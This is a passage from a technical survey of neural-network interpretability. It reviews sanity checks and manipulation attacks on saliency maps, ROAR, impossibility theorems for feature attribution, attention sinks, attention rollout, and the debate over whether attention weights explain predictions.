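Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by leaving out the multiplier. On an Inception network, maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was roughly half that of the ordinary version. The rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was random. On text, by contrast, explanations from a BERT language model that they had fine-tuned to classify sentiment changed under randomisation with or without the multiplier. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its vector, and positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains. The averages cover only ten inputs, but this reasoning is plausible and leads to the practical recommendation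 that users compare maps with and without the multiplier.

The familiar shape in the map is thus partly a copy of the image. Someone who looks only at absolute values could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Showing positive and negative scores in different colours would at least reveal that the signs had changed.

### Is the test fair?

A saliency map can stay the same when the network is randomized even if the method is sound. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it, but a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task therefore confounds the comparison, and they designed tasks in which trained and random networks should respond to different things.

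In one of these, they chose half of the MNIST images at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one, even on ordinary digits. In another, some images had a rectangle or an empty circle next to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each with 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the object each network was trained to identify. They also put pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps focused on the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both pictures. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation did equally well.

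These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the learned weights, but not that it usually does. Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye, and their results don't overturn the original failures on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Someone debugging an ordinary classifier has good reason to worry about a map that stays the same when all the classifier's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test. They mainly object that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they studied pass when the task is suitable.

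The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomisation. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored only 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the model than on the method. But the EfficientDet result arises because that network has no ReLUs, which makes guided backpropagation identical to the raw gradient. The test also used only 15 images.

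Other critics object to the order of randomisation. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers still compute what they did before, so a map that reflects strong activations in those layers may rightly stay similar. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) finds that randomising from the top only mildly affects some activation statistics, and illustrates this with LRP maps for the image classifier VGG-16. It also points out that noisy methods have an advantage in the test, because two noisy maps differ even if they have the same underlying content. This matters for the raw gradient, whose maps are notoriously noisy, although that alone doesn't show that it passed because of noise.

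The similarity measures can mislead in the opposite direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a high SSIM between Faster R-CNN's maps before and after randomisation, partly because the random network produced a checkerboard pattern. The SSIM stayed high even though the pattern's centre moved across the image. In the original experiments on Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two methods that failed had among the highest SSIMs, but Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as a pass.

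Earlier randomisation tests had set no threshold for how different two saliency maps must be. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) proposes counting a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and new maps below 0.99. The results are then averaged over layers and images to judge the method on a whole dataset. The threshold comes from image-quality research in which people rated a similarity of 0.99 or more as excellent. Having a fixed threshold makes the test repeatable, but this one is very lenient, because two maps with an SSIM of 0.98 count as different even though they look almost the same to people. Sriram and Conati acknowledge that some uses will need a stricter standard.

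### Changes that should not matter

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this by adding a constant $m$ to every input and adjusting the network to cancel it. If a first-layer neuron computes $w^\top x + b$, a new bias gives the same value for the shifted input:

$$w^\top(x+m) + \big(b - w^\top m\big) = w^\top x + b$$

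Kindermans and colleagues compared two versions of a three-layer MNIST network that was 98.3% accurate. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions.

The raw gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input did not. Before the shift, the black background had the value 0 and so received no score. After the shift, the white ink had the value 0, so the ink received no score and the background could receive one. The LRP maps also changed. The integrated gradients maps changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data.

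They then produced a shift that makes the map show whatever picture they want. If $s$ is the desired map for an image $x$, the shift is

$$m = \frac{s}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. The shifted image is $x + m = s/\nabla f(x)$, and multiplying it by the gradient gives exactly $s$. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible, and the cat still appeared in the maps of gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. An exception was PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from how the data vary.

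The result from Kindermans and colleagues is mainly a warning about baselines. If one adds the same shift to the input and the baseline, their difference is unchanged, and so is the integrated gradients map. Someone who knows how the data were prepared can therefore avoid the distortion. But the distortion would be much harder to notice in audio or text, where one cannot check the map by eye, and Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data does not protect against every transformation.

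Guided backpropagation passes the constant-shift test although it failed the randomisation tests. The shift leaves the weights unchanged, so the test cannot detect when a method depends too little on them.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and looked for barely visible changes to the image that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Their attack repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the map, then adjusts the image slightly in the direction that distorts the map most. One version lowers the scores of the 1,000 or so most important pixels, a second moves the centre of the map, and a third shifts the map's focus to a chosen region. In one example, the third version moved the focus from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still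 correctly recognised the truck.

They tested the raw gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images. When each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255), the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, although integrated gradients was the most resistant to them. The network's confidence in its predictions barely changed.

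For the raw gradient, the reason lies in the curvature of the network's output:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its map cannot change. In a curved model with many inputs, tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits with the finding that CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller than ImageNet ones, were harder to attack.

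Ghorbani and colleagues say this does not show that the maps are unfaithful. The gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity has changed. A map that stayed the same would be wrong for one of the images. The danger is in how people use the map. A doctor might use the highlighted part of a scan to choose where to take a biopsy, and someone could alter the scan to move the highlight without changing the network's diagnosis. Random changes also affect the map, so even without an attacker there is reason not to read much into the exact ranking of individual pixels.

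### Removing pixels and retraining

If a method finds the pixels that matter, removing them should reduce the network's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered pictures still contained most of the useful information.

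Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network after each removal. It ranks the pixels in every training and test image by score and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks from scratch for each method and removal level. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, the worst possible ranking looked good without retraining because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy correctly stayed high until the removal reached the informative features.

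The table gives the accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels. A lower figure means the method found more of the information. Birdsnap contains pictures of bird species, and Food 101 contains pictures of dishes.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
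| Raw gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance at this level and at nearly every other, although guided backpropagation did slightly better than chance when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, a network could still reach 65.02% accuracy after SmoothGrad was used to remove 90% of the pixels from the images. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

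Part of the difference comes from the sign, because a ranking by signed score puts strongly negative pixels last, although they may matter as much to the prediction as strongly positive ones. Squaring a single map removes the sign, and this alone made the basic methods slightly better than random. So their poor results are partly due to how ROAR ranked the scores, and don't necessarily apply to heatmaps of absolute values. But the sign cannot explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues leave unexplained. They did notice that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

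That difference may itself affect the score, since a network can probably guess a missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than a missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found similar differences with ROAR on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but matched it after its maps were smoothed. Smoothing adds no new information about the network, so smoothness itself seems to improve ROAR scores.

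ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one that produced the map. If the same information appears in two places and the original network used only one, the new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was right. A large fall in accuracy is good evidence that a method found informative pixels, but a small fall or none is weaker evidence that it failed.

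### What attribution scores cannot settle

These experiments test particular methods on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They consider a user who wants to use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behavior, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output.

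The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's score comes only from its own function.
- **A rich enough class of models.** The model's behaviour near the input doesn't fix its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

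Integrated gradients meets the first two conditions. So does SHAP, a popular method that builds on the same idea as Shapley–Shubik.

An example with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. The score reflects the whole distance from the baseline, while the question concerns only what happens near the input. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because $f$ or $g$ can be a term in a larger sum.

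"No better than random guessing" describes the user's answers; the scores themselves are not random. Suppose that on seeing a score of 1, the user answers "the output will rise" with probability $p$. The user is then right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a biased coin without seeing the score. Reading the score differently can't raise this total, because the score is the same for both models.

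This is a worst-case result over all the models in the class. Scores from a particular trained network may still be useful, because training may rarely produce a function like $g$, but the user would need evidence of that beyond the scores themselves. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to three practical tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features it relies on, and advising people how to change an unfavourable decision.

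The theorem does not cover every question. If the user only wants to divide up the difference in output from the baseline, a complete method does that by definition. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's integrated gradients score by its distance from the baseline gives the slope. The raw gradient, which is not complete, correctly gives the effect of very small changes, with a slope of 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. It can still be badly wrong about larger changes. For $g$, extrapolating from the gradient gives an output of 2 when $x$ is lowered from 1 to 0.5, but the output stays at 1.

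The most direct solution is to run both models again at 1.1, which gives 1.1 for $f$ and 0.8 for $g$ and answers the original question. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is clearly defined, repeated evaluations can do better than many complicated attribution methods. This takes a lot of computation when the question involves many features at once, and the altered inputs still have to be realistic.

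In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace failed randomisation tests, sensitivity to the baseline and disagreements between methods to assumptions behind attribution scores that papers often leave implicit, such as the choice of reference input and the path from it. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, which would make results easier to compare but would not show which choice is right.

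Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, with 305 theorems checked by the proof program Lean. When two features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, two training runs may produce equally accurate models that rely on different features of the pair. A ranking of the two features must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the features tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over several models, which makes the ranking more stable, but the average describes the group of models rather than the one that made the prediction.

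## Reading attention weights

Gradient methods need at least one backward pass to score the parts of an input. Attention layers already compute weights that look like such scores, and researchers could read them without extra computation.

### One attention layer

Early neural translation systems used a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, to compress the source sentence into a single vector. A second recurrent network then wrote the translation from that vector. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept a vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before writing word $i$ of the translation, their network compares each $h_j$ with its own current state $s_{i-1}$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes a weighted average:

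$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp e_{ij}}{\sum_k \exp e_{ik}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The function $a$ is a small network trained with the rest of the system. The middle formula is the softmax, which also turns logits into probabilities. For example, it turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The average $c_i$ then helps determine the next word.

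The vector $h_j$ comes from two recurrent networks that read the sentence in opposite directions, so it contains information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position $j$. Even in this simple case, therefore, a large weight on a position does not show that the word there was responsible for the output.

### Many heads and layers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and built a translation system, the transformer, around attention. Each position $i$ has a vector $x_i$, and three learned matrices turn it into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the more of the value at $j$ goes into the output at $i$:

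$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the queries and keys. Dot products tend to get larger as $d$ increases, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that very large scores would push the softmax's gradients close to zero during training.

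An attention head is one such computation with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight heads in each attention layer, and another matrix combines their outputs. A residual connection adds the result to each position's existing vector, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text, a mask prevents each position from using later ones. The first position therefore gives all its attention weight to itself.

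The standard version of BERT, a transformer trained to predict hidden words in a text, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a passage of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), it computes about 2.4 million attention weights.

### Why the weights looked like an explanation

Attention weights have several properties that designers of gradient methods had to build in. They are non-negative and sum to one, so people can read them as percentages. They require no baseline and are part of the model's computation. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) calls attention naturally interpretable because a weight shows how much a word counts in computing the next vector at a position. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that their design might also make models more interpretable.

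The early examples were encouraging. In the translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues, the weights followed the change in word order from "European Economic Area" to "zone économique européenne". When the network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it drew on both English words to produce "l'", which makes sense because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to image captions. Their network divides a photograph into a grid of 196 overlapping regions and computes a new set of weights over them for each word of the caption. They found that maps of these weights matched human intuition and helped make sense of mistakes, such as a caption that wrongly mentioned a clock. But they judged the maps by eye, after enlarging and smoothing them. They also trained the network with a penalty that encouraged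 it to spread its attention over the whole image in the course of a caption, so the maps partly reflect that choice.

### What individual heads do

Clark and colleagues tested a similar idea more quantitatively. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they treated the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and compared these predictions with linguists' annotations. A head that tracks direct objects, for instance, should link each object to its verb. The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance works best for that relation.

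| Relation | Best head | Fixed-distance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The results for direct objects and determiners are impressive because BERT was trained without grammatical labels. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system. But no single head did well at grammar as a whole, and for some relations the best head barely beat the baseline. Grammatical information seems to be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier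 on all the attention weights and standard word vectors, and it found the correct grammatical parent of 77% of words.

Heads in larger language models specialise too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next, and retrieval heads, which fetch information from the text. An induction head could help a model continue "Ada" with "Lovelace" if the full name has already appeared. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) found that fewer than 7% of heads in an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an importance score above 0.001 across eight functions, including retrieval and calculation. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová analyse a simplified model of training in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), in which the heads begin alike, then specialise one after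 another. They note that many heads in real networks remain redundant.

If a head reliably links objects to verbs, the network has computed something related to grammar, but a particular prediction may not have depended on that link. Researchers disagree about how to test whether it did.

### A weight is not a contribution

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so the size of each word's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to two words whose value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first word contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4. The second word's contribution is therefore five times as long, although its weight is a quarter as large.

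Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone:

$$\big\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\big\|, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The function $f$ includes the value matrix $W^V$, with its constant $b^V$, and the output matrix $W^O$, which transforms the head's result before it joins the rest of the network. In BERT, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average within a head. This variation was systematic. Common words had shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector. The corresponding correlation for attention weights was only 0.06. BERT thus reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which a map of attention weights cannot show.

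The correction also improved word alignment. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and compared its attention with alignments made by people. The best layer had an error rate of 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two established alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

These figures match the German words to the English word that the decoder has just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched them to the word it was about to write, the best error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. In one example, the decoder had just read "a" and was about to write "student". The earlier layers gave most weight to "ein" (a) and the later ones to "Schüler" (student). Someone who used only an early layer to explain why the network wrote "student" would therefore pick out "ein" instead of "Schüler".

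Vector lengths are also an incomplete measure of contribution because they ignore direction. Vectors of length 0.08 and 0.4 add up to one of length 0.48 if they point the same way, but only 0.32 if they point in opposite directions. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers hardly use.

### Attention sinks

The gap between weight and contribution is widest at attention sinks, positions that receive a large weight but add little content. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. [SEP] usually appears twice in 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give the two markers about 1.6% in total. The head that links direct objects to verbs attends mostly to [SEP] when the current word is not a noun. They therefore suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing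 when its function does not apply.

Kobayashi and colleagues found support for this. The [SEP] vectors tend to be shortest where their attention weights are largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so they still contribute little.

In language models that write text, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across it while trying to save memory on long texts. When they let Llama-2-13B use only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60.

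Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. They argue that the surplus goes to the first token because every later position can attend to it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token received, on average, more than 30% of the weight in 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in the base version of LLaMA3-8B. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors were also much shorter than average, and the share of heads was still 91% with random tokens as input. When Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one, sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters.

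A sink token adds almost nothing itself, but it is important to the model because it keeps weight away from other tokens. If the sink has a weight of 0.9, the others share 0.1. Without the sink, the softmax would scale their weights up tenfold, and a head that had added very little would add a large vector. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that models use sinks to avoid mixing too much information between positions.

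Models can also work without sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained language models with seven billion parameters and added gates that could turn down each head's output depending on the current input. The sinks disappeared, with little effect on perplexity. This fits the idea that a sink mainly serves to switch off a head, though *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that different architectures must produce sinks by different mechanisms.

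Some heavily weighted tokens carry information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink by the mismatch between its weight and its contribution, so a large weight alone isn't enough to identify one. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a token with both a large weight and a large value vector can dominate a head's output. According to research that *BOS Summary* (2026) cites, the sink in models that combine images and text encodes global information that affects what the model writes. Some vision transformers also use a few image patches to store information about the whole picture, so a patch of sky may be bright in an attention map for reasons that have little to do with the sky.

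Many people leave the sinks out of a map and rescale the remaining weights, which can also mislead. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to [SEP], 0.04 to one word and 0.01 to another. After rescaling, the two words have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a head that was doing almost nothing appears to focus strongly on the first word.

### Combining the layers

A weight in a late layer refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix $W$, whose rows contain the weights that each position gives to the others. Because the residual connection carries each position's old vector forward, they then average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ and multiply the results across layers:

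$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Take a decoder with two layers and two tokens. The first token can use only itself, so its row is always (1, 0). The second token's row is (0.6, 0.4) in the first layer and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. Averaging with the identity gives (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), and the second row of the product is

$$0.1\,(1,\,0) + 0.9\,(0.3,\,0.7) = (0.37,\,0.63)$$

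Rollout therefore attributes 37% of the second token's final vector to the first token and 63% to the second. The last layer's weights alone would give 20% and 80%. Multiplying the original matrices without the identity would give 68% and 32%, ranking the first token above the second. The result depends heavily on how we represent the residual connection.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation between these effects and the last layer's attention was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. But the first layer's raw weights, computed before information from different positions has mixed, did almost as well, at 0.69. On a sentiment classifier, the correlation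 with input gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights and only 0.13 for rollout.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also tested attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each input word. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer but takes far longer to compute for long texts.

Both methods favour early tokens in a decoder, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. In the two-token example, if the second token split its weight equally in every layer, the share rollout attributes to that token would fall by a quarter per layer. After 12 layers, rollout would attribute 97% of the second token's vector to the first token, whatever the two words were. Attention sinks make this worse. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six language models, three of them decoders, and found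 that the scores concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

Rollout ignores most of what a transformer does besides mixing positions, including the value and output matrices, the feed-forward networks and the normalisation that rescales vectors between steps. It also assumes that the residual connection and the attention output always contribute equally, although their sizes vary.

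*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) shows how much these omissions can matter. Rola computed rollout for DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision transformer, and measured the difference between the two most dissimilar rows of the rollout matrix on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference averaged 0.0022 over 512 images. If rollout described the whole computation, every patch would end up with almost the same vector. But the network's patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate depth, so the parts that rollout ignores must keep them distinct.

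Rollout also cannot represent evidence against a class, because all its values are non-negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout produces the same map whichever class is being explained. Other methods, such as the one in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), use gradients to produce a separate map for each class.

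## The dispute over attention as explanation

If the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a prediction, the weights should roughly match other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations in 2019 and found that neither held consistently. In the dispute that followed, the two sides accepted many of the same results but often addressed different questions.

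### Correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace trained networks on seven two-way classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one inference task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The classification texts ranged from single sentences of film reviews to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For a two-way task, this gives

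$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ contains the output layer's weights and $\sigma$ converts a raw score into a probability.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used the gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and the other used the change in the output when a word is left out. The paper also tested a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The table gives average rank correlations.

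| Task | LSTM, gradient | Simple encoder, gradient | LSTM, leaving words out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the two encoders differ because the LSTM's vectors, unlike the simple encoder's, may already mix information from many words.

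They acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, and that ranking many irrelevant words may add noise to the correlation. But that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and the effect of leaving words out, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on the inference task. Attention might still agree with them about the few most important words, which the correlation cannot show.

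To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often made little difference to the output, even when one word had a large weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. In the film review that the network scored at 0.01, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the score stayed at 0.01.

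Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a text has three words whose vectors would give raw scores of −4, −6 and −5 on their own. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an average of −5, and therefore an output of 0.007, even though they have no word in common. If the LSTM has spread the same evidence over every position, any weights will give the same output.

The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights tended to change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

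### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and inserted weights that the network might never produce, a possibility they had mentioned themselves. They also chose new weights for each text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce them all. Finally, a two-way classifier reduces a film review, which averages 179 words, to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same number.

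Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether the tasks were suitable. They retrained the LSTM, giving every word the same weight. On the two news tasks, the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both tasks. One of them was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlation.

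For the remaining tasks, they asked whether the weights contain information about which words matter. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives F1 scores for the LSTM and for the simple network with different weights.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb reviews | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
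| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

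The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore can't be arbitrary, although the gain on SST is tiny.

The adversary in the last row is a complete model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original LSTM's predictions while using different attention weights:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

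Here $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD measures how far their predictions differ and KL how far their attention weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention weights differ. This method produces one set of parameters that has to work for every text, unlike the separate search for each text.

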